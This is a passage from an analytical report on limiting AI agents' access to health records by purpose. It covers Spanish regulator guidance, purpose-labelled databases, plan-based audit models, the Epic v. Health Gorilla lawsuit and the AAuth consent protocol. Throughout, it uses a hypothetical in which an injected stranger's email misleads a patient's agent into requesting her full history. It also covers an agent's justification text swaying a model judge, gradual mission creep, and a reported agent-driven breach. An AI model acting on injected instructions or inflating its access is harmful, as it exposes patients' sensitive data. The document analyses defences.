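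The AEPD also wants organisations to keep an agent's memory for each purpose separate. Login details that a user supplied for one purpose should not be available when the agent logs in for another. This would help in the case where the patient approved a token for a repeat prescription in spring and the agent was still using it for something else in autumn.

Finally, the AEPD borrows a rule of thumb from computer security, the "Rule of 2". An agent may have at most two of the following without human supervision: exposure to text nobody has checked, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically. The patient's agent has all three, because it reads her inbox, opens medical documents and sends messages. Under the rule, someone would have to supervise it or remove one of the three. The AEPD calls this a minimum for security and adds that data protection requires more. An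 agent with only two of the three could still read far more than its task requires.

### The first breach notification

In September 2026 the AEPD announced that an organisation had notified it of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, the first such report it had received. Its guidance on purpose could not have prevented the breach. According to *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report* (Reuters, in The Straits Times), a third party allegedly used an agent to attack the organisation with limited human intervention. The agent logged into a system, searched it for weaknesses and found one that let it alter personal data and view invoices. The AEPD named neither the organisation nor the language model, and was still reviewing the information.

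The headline "Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent" (Markovic, 2026) leaves out the word "allegedly", but the AEPD's claim was more limited. The agency had received a notification that it had not finished checking, and it said that one case was not enough to establish a trend.

As in the Medicare case, the agent apparently had no grant to exceed, so there was no permitted purpose to compare its actions with.

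### Purpose-based access control

Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems*, attach purposes to the data. An administrator first arranges the purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top and more specific ones below. A hospital's tree might look like this:

```
any purpose
├── care
│   ├── treatment
│   └── scheduling
├── billing
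└── research
    ├── hospital studies
    └── commercial studies
```

Each item of data has a label with two sets of purposes, allowed and prohibited. A label can cover a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry, so the date of a referral can have a different label from the diagnosis next to it. A request also has a purpose, the access purpose. The database releases an item only if the request meets both of these conditions:

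1. The access purpose is one of the allowed purposes or lies below one in the tree.
2. The access purpose is not one of the prohibited purposes and lies neither above nor below one.

Suppose the label on the patient's history allows care and research but prohibits commercial studies.

| Access purpose | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| treatment | Released | It lies below care |
| hospital studies | Released | It lies below research, on a different branch from commercial studies |
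| commercial studies | Refused | The label prohibits it |
| research | Refused | The label allows it, but it lies above commercial studies |
| billing | Refused | It lies below neither care nor research |

The purpose "research" is refused even though it is on the list of allowed purposes, because permission for research in general would also cover commercial studies, which are prohibited. A researcher at the hospital has to give the more specific purpose.

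With this label, "scheduling" would also release the history, because scheduling falls under care. The hospital can correct this by allowing the history only for treatment, and the referral letter for both treatment and scheduling. An agent that asks for the history to schedule an appointment then gets a refusal. This is the rule the hospital's policy lacked, and the hospital has to write it only once for each kind of document instead of for each errand.

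The database must still determine the purpose of the request, and Byun and Li consider three ways to do this. The simplest is for the requester to state it. This relies on the requester's honesty, though the database can check whether the requester's role permits that purpose, so that a billing clerk cannot claim to be treating a patient. An administrator can instead register each program with a fixed purpose. This works for a small program that does one job, but not for agents, which are useful because they do many. The database could also infer the purpose from the circumstances. If an employee in a shipping department looks up a customer's address during office hours, the purpose is presumably shipping.

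None of these works well for the patient's agent. It had a legitimate treatment purpose in spring, when it ordered her prescription, so a check on its role would let it state either "treatment" or "scheduling". If the stranger's email leads it to request the history and state "treatment" as the purpose, the database will release it. Health networks in the United States work similarly, with the organisation requesting a record declaring a purpose code. A check is more promising if the hospital can see, in the clinic's booking system, an open request that the agent did not write for a change of appointment. Even then, the patient might also have asked the agent for something else that day.

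The labels do make the agent easier to check, because it has to state its purpose when it asks for the history instead of leaving the hospital to guess. The hospital can record that purpose and later compare it with what the agent did.

### An action as part of a plan

In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) point out that earlier systems for enforcing purpose rules assume someone has already labelled each action with its purpose, and offer no method for labelling except intuition. They propose that a person acts for a purpose if they choose the action while planning to achieve that purpose.

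The main example concerns a physician who takes a patient's X-ray at a hospital and forwards her record to a private practice he owns, which has a new technique for finding bone damage. He says he needed the test for a diagnosis, which would count as treatment and so be allowed under American health-privacy rules. The auditor suspects that he wanted the fee.

If the X-ray already shows what is wrong, the referral is redundant, meaning that the physician could remove it from the sequence of actions and still make the diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues deliberately test for redundancy rather than necessity. Suppose two outside specialists could each make the diagnosis, and the physician has to consult one of them. Neither referral is necessary, because he could have chosen the other specialist, but whichever he makes is clearly for the diagnosis.

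To make this precise, they describe the physician's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in steps. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is clear" or "the X-ray is unclear"
- a set of actions, such as sending the record or making a diagnosis
- the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action
- a reward for each action in each state, which measures how well it serves the purpose
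- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less

A plan σ specifies one action for every state. The value of following the plan from state q is the reward for the next action, plus the discounted value of whatever state comes after it:

```
V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ P(q′ | q, σ(q)) · V(σ, q′)
```

The sum runs over all possible next states q′, with each term weighted by its probability. The best plans are those with the highest value. Two plans can have equal value when one adds a pointless step at the end, so Tschantz and colleagues also discard any plan that contains such a step.

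In the physician's model, the X-ray is clear with probability 0.9 and a diagnosis is worth 12. If the X-ray is clear, sending the record first delays the diagnosis by one step and reduces its value, so no best plan for treatment includes sending it. If the X-ray is unclear, the private test has an 80% chance of leading to a diagnosis, and every best plan includes sending the record. Sending the record is therefore for treatment only when the X-ray is unclear. This holds even in the 20% of unclear cases in which the test fails, because the purpose depends on the plan rather than the outcome.

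The auditor then uses the model to check whether any sequence of actions could both have come from a best plan for the permitted purpose and have produced the log. If none could, the physician was not planning for that purpose alone and has broken the rule. A program can do much of this check by solving the model twice, once with actions chosen freely and once with the logged actions forced. If forcing them lowers the value, no best plan contains them.

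The three researchers later compared this definition with ordinary usage in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). They gave survey participants short scenarios and asked whether an action was for a purpose. They compared the answers with two accounts, one requiring the action to be part of a plan to achieve the purpose and the other requiring it to actually further the purpose. The answers agreed better with the planning account. This gives some support for using that account in policies that ordinary people have to read, although a court interpreting the GDPR might not follow popular usage.

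### The appointment, with numbers

The patient's request can be modelled simply enough to solve by hand, using invented numbers. Changing the appointment is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The clinic changes the booking only if the agent supplies the referral's number and date, which are in the letter but not in the history.

| Sequence of actions | Value | Is it a best plan? |
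|---|---|---|
| Read letter, change booking | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Yes |
| Read letter, read history, change booking | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 | No, because reading the history only delays the change |
| Read letter, change booking, read history | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | No, because the agent could omit the last step |
| Read history, try to change booking | 0 | No, because the clinic refuses |

Suppose the hospital's log shows that the agent read the letter at 14:02 and the history at 14:03, and the clinic's log shows the new booking at 14:05. This is the second sequence in the table. Reading the history added nothing to the plan's value, so the agent did not read it in order to change the appointment. The auditor can conclude this without asking the agent for a reason or knowing about the stranger's email.

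The result depends heavily on the model. The agent might again explain that the clinic needs the history to assess how urgent the appointment is. If the clinic really would turn down half of requests without a history, and its refusal were final, the short plan would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The longer plan would still be worth 8.1, so reading the history would now be for the purpose. In this example, reading the history passes the test whenever the clinic would accept fewer than 90% of requests without one.

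That threshold is the discount factor. An auditor who chose 0.99 would have to excuse reading a complete medical file if doing so raised the chance of success by slightly more than one percentage point. In the model, delay is the only drawback of reading a document, so the less the delay matters, the more data the agent can justify collecting.

The definition is also weaker than the GDPR's necessity requirement. Suppose the history did contain the referral's number and date. An agent that skipped the letter and read the history would have a two-step plan worth 9, and removing either step would make the plan fail. Tschantz and colleagues' test would accept this plan, for the same reason that it accepts a referral to either of two specialists. Under the GDPR, the hospital could reasonably object that the letter would have done just as well. An auditor could make the letter the better choice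 by subtracting points for each sensitive document. The auditor would then have to decide how many points to subtract for a medical history, relative to the value of a convenient appointment.

Somebody also has to build the model. A hospital that handles thousands of appointment changes could reasonably build one once, using the clinics' published requirements, but nobody is likely to build one for every errand that a personal assistant might run. The hospital should not take the clinic's acceptance rate from the agent, because a misled agent could then supply a number to make its own behaviour look justified.

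### What an audit can rule out

Tschantz and colleagues assume that the person under audit plans rationally. Software agents often don't, and their most common failure in Cao and colleagues' benchmark was collecting too much data. An agent that fails the audit may have had no other purpose and just read more than it needed. It would be unfair to treat this as evidence of a bad motive, but the hospital still has a problem because the access was unnecessary. The test also flags harmless waste, such as checking the same calendar twice, so an auditor would probably want to restrict it to sensitive records.

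A gap in the log makes a violation harder to prove. If the hospital cannot see the messages between the agent and the clinic, it cannot rule out that the clinic asked for the history at 14:02. The auditor has to consider every sequence of events that fits the log, and cannot establish a violation if any of them is innocent.

Even a complete log can't prove that an access was for the permitted purpose. If the patient's X-ray was unclear, she needed the test, and the physician's referral fits a best plan for treatment. But a physician who cared only about his fee would also have sent the record. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance in such cases. This doesn't greatly trouble them, because the physician is at worst doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

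A rule that forbids a purpose reverses the test. If a hospital forbids physicians to refer patients for personal profit, the auditor looks for overlap between the log and the best plans for profit. The physician has obeyed the rule if there is no overlap, but otherwise the auditor cannot tell whether the rule was broken. Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only the overlapping cases that the permitted purpose cannot also explain. People may also pursue several purposes with a single plan, which makes it harder still to assign one purpose to each action.

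Their reassurance about wrong reasons is less convincing for an agent, because a document remains useful after the task that justified reading it. An agent that reads the referral letter at 14:02 and changes the booking at 14:03 has followed the best plan exactly. If it then forwards the letter to the stranger at 14:04 through the patient's own email account, the hospital's log will not show it.

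An audit also comes too late to recover the file. Some newer systems make the comparison before each call, using a judge model to decide whether the action fits the user's task. The hospital could do a limited version of this itself by working out the best plans for common tasks in advance and refusing any document that appears in none of them. For a change of appointment, it would release the letter and withhold the history, whatever purpose the agent stated.

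## Declared purposes in health-record exchange: Epic v. Health Gorilla

A hospital that has worked out which documents a task needs can ignore the purpose stated in a request. American hospitals have little freedom to do this when another provider's software requests a patient's file, because the national exchange networks expect them to release it if the request is marked "treatment". A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleges that a group of companies obtained nearly 300,000 records by using that label falsely. The suit concerns automated queries rather than AI agents, but it is a national-scale test of the simplest method Byun and Li considered, in which the requester states its own purpose.

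### How a query gets an answer

Two frameworks let American healthcare providers fetch records from one another. Private organisations created Carequality, and Congress created the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which the federal government operates (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Transfer Order*, 2026). Carequality reports that it serves more than 600,000 care providers and 4,200 hospitals and supports the exchange of 1.2 billion clinical documents a month (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*).

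Suppose the heart patient falls ill while travelling and goes to a clinic that has never seen her before.

1. The clinic's software sends out a query with a few details that identify her, such as her name and date of birth, and the declared purpose "treatment".
2. Her hospital's software confirms that the query comes from a participant in the network's directory.
3. It finds her file and returns the records, normally without anyone at the hospital reading the request.

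Through the exchange, a doctor can learn within moments which medicines a patient takes. Bloomberg Law's *Health Gorilla failed to protect data from bad actors, suit says* reports that, according to the complaint, providers get records in real time by supplying basic demographic information. *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, an article in the newsletter Health API Guy, adds that, according to the complaint, participants must answer treatment queries automatically.

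Companies called implementers connect clinics and other organisations to the frameworks and decide who gets into the directory. Contracts bind both the implementers and the customers they admit. Carequality told Fierce Healthcare that implementers are responsible for overseeing their connections and making sure they comply. The hospital that releases the file has usually never dealt with the requester and relies on a judgement that an implementer made before the query was sent.

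The hospital that receives a declaration can't tell from it whether the stated purpose is true. The implementer can find out more by asking what its customer does, but it doesn't see whether the customer actually treats patients. A company that supplies record software to many hospitals can compare queries across all of them. Nobody asks the patient, who would know at once if she had never heard of the clinic requesting her records.

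The *Website Substitute Notice* that Mosaic, a healthcare provider, published for its patients says that every organisation connected through Health Gorilla had claimed treatment as its purpose. Epic, which supplies Mosaic's record software, first became suspicious because of anomalies in exchange trends across hospitals and concerns reported by other customers.

### The complaint

Epic filed the suit in a federal court in California, together with OCHIN, a health technology provider, and three health systems: Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, an implementer that competes with Epic. The other defendants include several Health Gorilla customers, such as RavillaMed, GuardDog Telehealth, SelfRx and a group of companies under the name Mammoth. The plaintiffs allege fraud, breach of contract and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,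 which Amazon also used against Perplexity.

According to the complaint, Health Gorilla connected companies to the frameworks despite knowing, or having clear signs, that they wanted records for impermissible purposes. The companies then allegedly marketed the records to lawyers looking for people with particular diagnoses who could join mass lawsuits. The figure of nearly 300,000 covers only records from organisations that use Epic's software. Epic says in its announcement, *What you put up with is what you stand for*, that the defendants also took an unknown number from elsewhere, including the Department of Veterans Affairs.

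The complaint alleges that the defendants faked evidence for each check that an implementer or a hospital might make. To look like healthcare providers, they allegedly used shell companies, fictitious websites and sham National Provider Identification numbers, which are meant to identify genuine providers. Because a company that treats patients also produces records, they allegedly sent clinically useless documents back into the network to give the impression of care. If so, the harm went beyond the loss of privacy, because a doctor may have to read through these documents to find a patient's real notes.

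TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* sets out the allegations against RavillaMed, which offers care management for chronic conditions. RavillaMed allegedly obtained more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back. The plaintiffs call this imbalance a red flag, along with a website with stock photographs and little information about how the company delivered its services. Neither fact proves much alone, because many small practices have poor websites, and a company that reviews medicines for other doctors might read many records and write few. The volume of records makes the innocent explanation harder to believe, but no court has yet tested that explanation.

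### Health Gorilla's defence

Health Gorilla (2026) rejects the allegations and says it suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of them, and began an investigation. It told Fierce Healthcare that Epic had raised concerns about four organisations three months before suing, and that Health Gorilla had since worked constructively with Epic and the network authorities.

In February, Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the plaintiffs had built the suit on facts it volunteered to help Epic investigate, and had turned a dispute about network governance into a federal case. It also argued that the parties should have used the dispute procedures in their contracts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. If implementers expect to be sued over what they disclose, they may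 disclose less, which would make false declarations harder to find.

Health Gorilla also accuses Epic of using the suit to deter competitors. Another company, Particle Health, brought an antitrust case against Epic in 2024 after a similar dispute over record exchange, and a judge has allowed part of it to proceed. Epic could have a commercial motive and still be right about the records. The motive matters more for deciding who should police the network, because a vendor that can detect suspicious queries and cut off the sender could use that power against a rival's honest customers.

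Another defendant, LlamaLab (2026), says that it helps patients and their lawyers retrieve records lawfully and that it belongs to neither network. Its founder complains that Epic treats "speed, innovation, friendship, and AI as evidence of wrongdoing". Nothing else in the dispute concerns AI as directly, and the alleged fraud would work equally well with an ordinary script that sent one query after another.

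### What GuardDog admitted

On 13 March GuardDog agreed to a judgment that would let it leave the case. It admitted that the chronic care and remote monitoring it had meant to provide "did not happen". Throughout its existence, it had requested, reviewed and summarised medical records and given them to law firms. Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records* reports that it got the records through Carequality "by asserting a treatment purpose". Its predecessor had done the same since 2022.

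Epic (2026) announced on 2 April that the court had entered the judgment. The judgment permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through either framework and orders it to delete those it had obtained. GuardDog paid no damages. The facts in the judgment come from the parties' agreement, not a trial, so they are GuardDog's admissions and do not bind the other defendants.

In the judgment, GuardDog states only that it "understood and believed" that Health Gorilla was aware of its business. A second article in Health API Guy, also called *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, goes further and lists among the admissions that Health Gorilla knew. GuardDog also says in the judgment that conversations with Health Gorilla's representatives, and with an executive at another defendant, Unit 387, led it to believe it could request records for treatment and then share them with law firms. Health Gorilla replied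 that GuardDog never claims to have told it about any use other than treatment.

Days later the two companies issued a joint statement that is hard to reconcile with the judgment. GuardDog's co-owner, Justine Hanna, said the company had always told Health Gorilla that its services were for treatment, "and they were". She said the patients had signed authorisations under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and that GuardDog understood the records would help in treating them, whether or not they had hired a law firm. The court filing probably deserves more weight, because GuardDog also accepted a permanent ban. But GuardDog had a reason to concede what Epic wanted, since the filing released it from an expensive lawsuit.

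Health Gorilla cited 21 recorded meetings and a jointly written marketing case study as evidence that GuardDog had consistently described its work as treatment. If the recordings are as Health Gorilla describes them, they support its claim that GuardDog deceived it. They are much weaker evidence that Health Gorilla vetted GuardDog, because the treatment purpose declared in the queries and the account given in the meetings both came from GuardDog.

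### SelfRx and the latest ruling

Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx in June. The suit had accused SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain, but the company now said it did not know who had taken them (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). Epic's *Abuse on the interoperability networks* quotes a sworn declaration in which SelfRx's founder says the company requested records for only 21 patients. Somebody had taken the rest using SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory.

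No court has ruled on whether the declaration is true. If it is, the network failed at the first of the four questions as well as the last, because hospitals were wrong about which company was asking and the purpose attached to each query was not SelfRx's own claim. A signed credential tied to a key, like those Kasselman and colleagues require for agents, could make it harder to use another company's identity, though it wouldn't help if SelfRx's own connection had been set up for someone else's use.

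Patients have also sued. On 7 August the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which decides whether related federal cases should go before one judge, assigned nine proposed class actions to Judge K. Michael Moore in southern Florida, who already had five of them. The panel said it intended to add Epic's suit. Some of these patients are also suing Epic and the hospitals, so the courts may have to decide whether those who answered the queries should have had better safeguards. But UPMC, a health system that told its patients about possible improper access, says it has to take part in the network.

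The panel decided where the cases will be heard but did not decide the disputed facts. It wrote in its order that "Health Gorilla's conduct led to all the alleged breaches", but it also listed as unresolved whether Health Gorilla's customers acquired records for impermissible purposes, and whether and when Health Gorilla knew. The Sequoia Project's case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, lists the GuardDog injunction and the dismissal of SelfRx but no decision on the motions to dismiss.

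### Testing the word "treatment"

When the hospital receives a query marked "treatment" from a participant in the directory, it can confirm that an implementer admitted the participant and that the frameworks permit the purpose. These checks don't show whether anyone is currently treating the patient. An honest clinic and a company collecting files for lawyers can send identical queries, and stronger encryption or a better signature would only give the hospital more certainty about who declared the purpose, not whether it is true.

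Even a true declaration covers only the purpose at the time of the request. Some organisations that treat patients also run another business, such as insurance or clinical trials, and may later use a record they fetched for treatment in that business. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on health-data exchange quoted by Fierce Healthcare, thinks Epic avoided this problem by challenging a use that almost nobody would defend. He warns that a broad ruling on what counts as treatment could still increase the legal risk for these mixed organisations.

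To check whether the declared purpose is true, the hospital needs evidence beyond what the requester wrote with the query. Several kinds of record could help, but each has a weakness, and waiting for any of them could delay a patient's care.

| Evidence | What it would support | How it could mislead | When waiting would delay care |
|---|---|---|---|
| An appointment | The clinic expects to see the patient | A company can enter a false booking in its own calendar | She arrives as an emergency or without booking |
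| A referral | Another clinician wanted her to have this care | The referrer may have a sham provider number, or the referral may be out of date | She went to the clinic directly, or the referrer's office is closed |
| Clinical notes sent back | The clinic did something for her | The notes may be worthless documents, as the complaint alleges | Always, if the hospital insists on them first, because notes follow treatment |
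| The patient's confirmation | She knows the clinic and wants it to have her file | Whoever sent the query may have supplied a false contact number | She is unconscious, confused or out of reach |

The value of each piece of evidence depends on who holds it. A booking in the requester's calendar adds little to the requester's word, but a referral that the hospital's own cardiologist wrote last week is strong evidence, because a stranger would have had to tamper with the hospital's records to fake it. For the same reason, the hospital should contact the patient using the number already in her file. The patient also has to confirm the specific use of her records. The patients whose authorisations GuardDog describes may well have wanted their lawyers to have the records, but their agreement does not make a legal claim a treatment purpose.

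Don Rucker, a former national coordinator for health IT, told Fierce Healthcare that a requester without permission from the patient, the payer or the provider, and without a signed business agreement, should not get the data. This rule would replace a claim about purpose with an authorisation that somebody can check. It would probably suit a patient moving to a new doctor who has time to approve the transfer. It would need an exception for emergencies, which would give a dishonest company a reason to declare them falsely.

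A network could avoid most of the delay by releasing records at once and checking a random sample afterwards. If 5% of a participant's treatment claims are false and the network asks the patients in 60 of its queries whether they know the clinic, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), assuming that the patients answer and remember correctly. Sixty calls is a small number compared with the 17,000 records that RavillaMed allegedly obtained in a month. If the account of SelfRx's founder is right, nearly every call about queries made under SelfRx's name would have reached someone whose records the company had never requested.

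Sampling works best against companies that lie often. It would probably miss a single false query from an otherwise honest clinic, which is the more likely pattern if a software agent there misreads its task once. It also detects false queries only after the records have been sent. GuardDog can delete its own files, as the court ordered, but that does not remove the copies it gave to law firms.

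## When the agent writes its own justification: the AAuth protocol

The exchange networks in the Epic case rely on the requester's own statement when they release a patient's file, and nobody asks the patient. AAuth, a proposed protocol for agents, provides a way to ask the patient for permission and show her the reason for the request, which the agent writes itself. Hardt, who also edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, describes the design in *AAuth Protocol* (2026), an Internet-Draft whose version 11 is dated 25 September 2026.

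Hardt argues that agents, unlike traditional software, "need to explain what they're doing and why". Chen and colleagues complained that no standard mechanism carries such an explanation to the user, and AAuth defines one.

### The person server

When the patient's agent contacts the hospital under AAuth, a fourth party, the person server, also takes part. This online service represents the patient to everyone else. It keeps track of which agents act for her, asks for her consent and issues tokens to those agents. Each agent acts for exactly one person and signs every request with its own key.

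The patient chooses her person server and can move to another. But the protocol allows one organisation to fill several roles, so the company that makes her assistant could also run her person server, and would then be judging requests from its own agent.

A hospital can also use AAuth without a person server. It can decide whether to grant access based only on the agent's identity, or it can send the patient to its own login page. In both cases, the hospital never learns what task the agent is supposed to be doing.

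### A mission in plain language

AAuth calls the task a mission. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), an April draft, traces the idea to a military doctrine in which a commander gives a unit an objective and constraints, and the unit then works without asking permission at every step.

The agent proposes the mission in ordinary language and can list the services it expects to use. For the appointment, it might send this to the person server:

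```json
{
  "description": "Move the appointment with the heart specialist to a week when the patient is free, using her calendar and the referral letter.",
  "resources": [
    "https://calendar.example",
    "https://records.hospital.example"
  ]
}
```

The patient can question the agent about the proposal or change the wording before she approves it. The person server then stores the approved text with the agent's identifier, the time of approval and, if she wants one, an expiry date. It computes a hash of the stored record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. This hash identifies the mission in every later token. Hardt prefers it to an arbitrary number because a person server could later attach the number to a different text.

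The agent may later approach a service that is not on the list of services, if the person server's policy allows it. A mission can also list tools that the agent may use without asking each time, but the protocol does not enforce that list.

A mission ends when the patient accepts the agent's report that the work is complete, when it expires, or when someone revokes it. Nobody can restart it, and the person server must refuse further requests under it. The patient approved the "records.read" token in spring for a repeat prescription. Under AAuth, a mission for that task could have ended with the prescription, and an access token lasts an hour at most, so the agent would have had to propose a new mission in autumn. But missions are optional, and patients don't get this protection if their person server doesn't use them.

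### One request, step by step

Suppose the patient has approved the mission. The agent then reads the stranger's email and concludes that the clinic requires her complete history. The hospital offers two scopes, "referrals.read" and "history.read".

1. The agent asks the person server for a person token, a signed statement that identifies the patient to the hospital. The server confirms that the mission is active and belongs to this agent, and includes the mission's hash in the token.
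2. The agent presents the person token to the hospital and asks for "history.read". The hospital releases nothing yet. It returns a resource token, a signed description of the access that the agent wants.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the person server, together with a justification.
4. The person server checks that the tokens match and compares the request with the mission and the agent's earlier requests. It can decide at once or ask the patient.
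5. If the answer is yes, the person server issues an access token. The agent presents it to the hospital, which checks it and releases the history.

The resource token in step 2 might contain these fields, among others:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://records.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://personserver.example",
  "sub": "8f14e45f",
  "agent_jkt": "NzbLsXh8",
  "scope": "history.read",
  "mission_s256": "dBjftJeZ"
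}
```

The first two fields identify the hospital that issued the token and the person server that should receive it. The "sub" field holds a pseudonym for the patient, which the person server should use only with this hospital. The next field holds a fingerprint of the agent's key. The hospital copies the mission's hash from the person token, and the person server rejects the request if the copy doesn't match the original, so the agent cannot drop the mission partway through. In Hardt's August version, the agent sent the hash to the data holder. Now the data holder gets it in a token signed by the person server.

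In step 3 the agent sends this:

```json
{
  "resource_token": "eyJhbGc...",
  "presented_token": "eyJhbGc...",
  "justification": "Full history required so that the clinic can assess urgency before offering a later date."
}
```

The first two values are signed tokens, shortened here. The third is a sentence that the agent may leave out, and Hardt has not yet specified what it should contain.

If the person server asks the patient, it must visually separate the hospital's words from the agent's and attribute the agent's words to the agent. The hospital's part of the screen might read "Complete medical record, including diagnoses, prescriptions and test results", and the agent's part would give the sentence about urgency. Alice saw much less when her assistant wanted to book a park, because she was shown only the names of the scopes.

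The patient can also ask a question, such as "Why does the clinic need all this to change a date?" The person server passes the question to the agent, which must answer, submit a revised request or withdraw. Hardt calls this a clarification chat and recommends a limit of five rounds. An agent that had merely asked for too much might then request "referrals.read" instead, since the letter is enough.

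A misled agent might reply, "The clinic's email says it cannot confirm a new date without the history." The patient could then read the email and ring the clinic, so she would learn more by asking where the requirement came from than by asking why the agent wants the file. But the agent might just repeat that the clinic has to assess urgency, which gives her nothing to check.

### Who decides, and what the hospital learns

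The patient supervises the agent by default, but the person server can delegate the decision to a separate supervision server, so she might never see the request. In the July version, Hardt described the decision-maker as "human or AI", and the April draft also allowed a set of rules to decide. Version 11 leaves the supervision protocol to a later document. AAuth therefore specifies in detail how to verify each token, but not how to judge whether a request for a medical history fits a mission to move an appointment. As a result, two person servers could reach opposite decisions on the same request and both comply with the protocol.

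The access token that reaches the hospital contains the patient's pseudonym, the scope, the agent's public key and the mission's hash. It doesn't include the mission's text or the justification, and it doesn't name the agent. The hospital learns that a person server approved "history.read" for this patient under some mission, but it cannot compare the request with the task.

This protects the patient's privacy, since a mission might mention why she is busy that week, but it also makes the hospital rely on a service it did not choose. Hardt tells such data holders to apply their own policy as well. The hospital could, for example, refuse to release a full history to any agent, but it would have to do so without knowing whether this agent needed one.

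A hospital that wants more control can run an access server, which applies the hospital's policy and issues the access token itself. The access server receives the agent's identity and can send questions before it decides. The person server may answer from the mission, or pass the question to the patient or the agent. An answer such as "The clinic requires the history" means something different to the hospital depending on whether it came from the mission, the patient or the agent.

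In the April draft, the data holder's side could also return its own risk assessment with the token. The draft's example is a "high" rating for a bulk export by an agent that had never used the service. The assessment would have given the person server a warning that the agent did not write. In version 11, a successful response contains only the token and its lifetime.

### What the signatures cover

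Most of what the parties exchange under AAuth is cryptographically protected, but the protection means something different for each part.

| Part | Who writes it | What others can verify | What they cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's key and identity | The agent's provider | The request came from the holder of this key | Whether a stranger's text has misled the agent |
| Patient's pseudonym | The person server | It is the same person as last time | Her legal identity |
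| Scope | The agent chooses it and the hospital signs it | This is the access that the agent requested | Whether the task requires it |
| Mission | The agent drafts it and the patient approves it | The text has not changed since approval | Whether it matches what she wanted |
| Justification and answers | The agent | The agent sent these words | Whether they are true |

The agent signs the whole request, including the justification. If the justification turns out to be false, an investigator with a copy of the request can show which agent gave it, but this does not help the patient while she is deciding.

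Hardt treats the agent's answers to questions as untrusted input and requires the person server to sanitise them, along with justifications and mission descriptions, before display. Sanitising removes anything that a browser might run as code. It would delete a hidden script that pressed the "Approve" button on the patient's behalf, but not the sentence about urgency, which is ordinary text. If a language model makes the decision, a sentence telling it to approve the request could survive for the same reason.

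In the security section, Hardt acknowledges that sanitising does not stop an agent from misdescribing the access, understating what it covers or claiming a purpose that the data holder's description contradicts. Elsewhere in the draft he writes that the agent "chooses the words and gains from being believed". His remedy is the labelled consent screen and a rule that a person server must not decide solely on the agent's text if the data holder has described the same operation.

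The rule works best when an agent lies about what it will access. If the agent calls its request "appointment details" and the hospital describes the scope as the complete medical record, the patient can see the discrepancy. The rule helps much less when the agent gives a false reason for the access. The hospital knows what is in the record, but may not know what the clinic requires before it changes a booking. The claim about urgency does not contradict the hospital's description, so labelling it as the agent's claim warns the patient but does not give her a way to check it.

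### An agent that drafts both texts

The agent drafts both the mission and the justification that the person server compares with it. Suppose the agent had proposed "Manage the patient's heart care, including appointments and any records that the clinic may need". A patient in a hurry might approve this, and a request for her history would then fit the mission. The ICO warned organisations against purposes this broad. An agent could propose one without malice, since a general description is easier to write and leads to fewer refusals later.

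The order of events limits the problem. If the agent proposes the mission before it opens the inbox, the stranger cannot have influenced the wording, just as CaMeL's planner finishes its program before any model reads the email. The patient also approves the mission while she still remembers what she asked for. The agent writes its justification later, when it may have read anything, but the request can still be compared with the mission. Under the narrow mission, which mentions only the calendar and the referral letter, a request for twenty years of records should look out of place however well the agent explains it.

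The patient's own instruction would be an even better standard. AAuth does not require the person server to keep it, but the server may add fields to a mission. The server could store "Move my appointment with the heart specialist to a week when I am free" beside the agent's version, and the hash would cover both.

The server can also add its own facts. In an example from Hardt's April draft, an agent proposes research into a company's "top 3 competitors", and the server adds the competitors' names and a link to the company's current prices. For the patient, it could add the booking's reference number. Anyone judging a later request could then compare it with information the agent had not written.

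The agent can also revise its account of the work after it has read untrusted text. If the task changes, it submits an update, which the person server can accept on its own or refer to the patient. The mission and its hash stay the same, but from then on the server judges requests against the original mission plus the accepted updates. The stranger's email could lead the agent through a sequence like this:

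1. Move the appointment, using the calendar and the referral letter.
2. The clinic also wants a list of current medicines.
3. The clinic wants the results of the last two heart tests.
4. The clinic needs the full history to decide how urgent the appointment is.

The patient might accept each small change and end up approving something she would have refused at the start. Hardt describes this danger and recommends that the person server show the original mission and all accepted updates each time it asks about another. That would probably help here, because the fourth line looks strange beside the first. But the protocol allows a person server to ignore the recommendation if it has a good reason, and the recommendation offers no protection when the server accepts updates without asking. An agent could also achieve the same result through a series of separate missions.

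### What the log can show

The person server keeps a mission log, an ordered record of the agent's requests for tokens and permissions, its justifications, its updates, and the questions and answers. When it asks for the history, the log shows that the agent already has access to the referral letter, so a reader of the log might ask what the letter lacks.

An ordinary scope gives no such context. In July Hardt defended missions as a way to govern decisions that "cannot be reduced to predefined machine-evaluable rules". The appointment is a fair example, because a person who reads "move the appointment" can see without a written rule that twenty years of diagnoses are more than the task needs.

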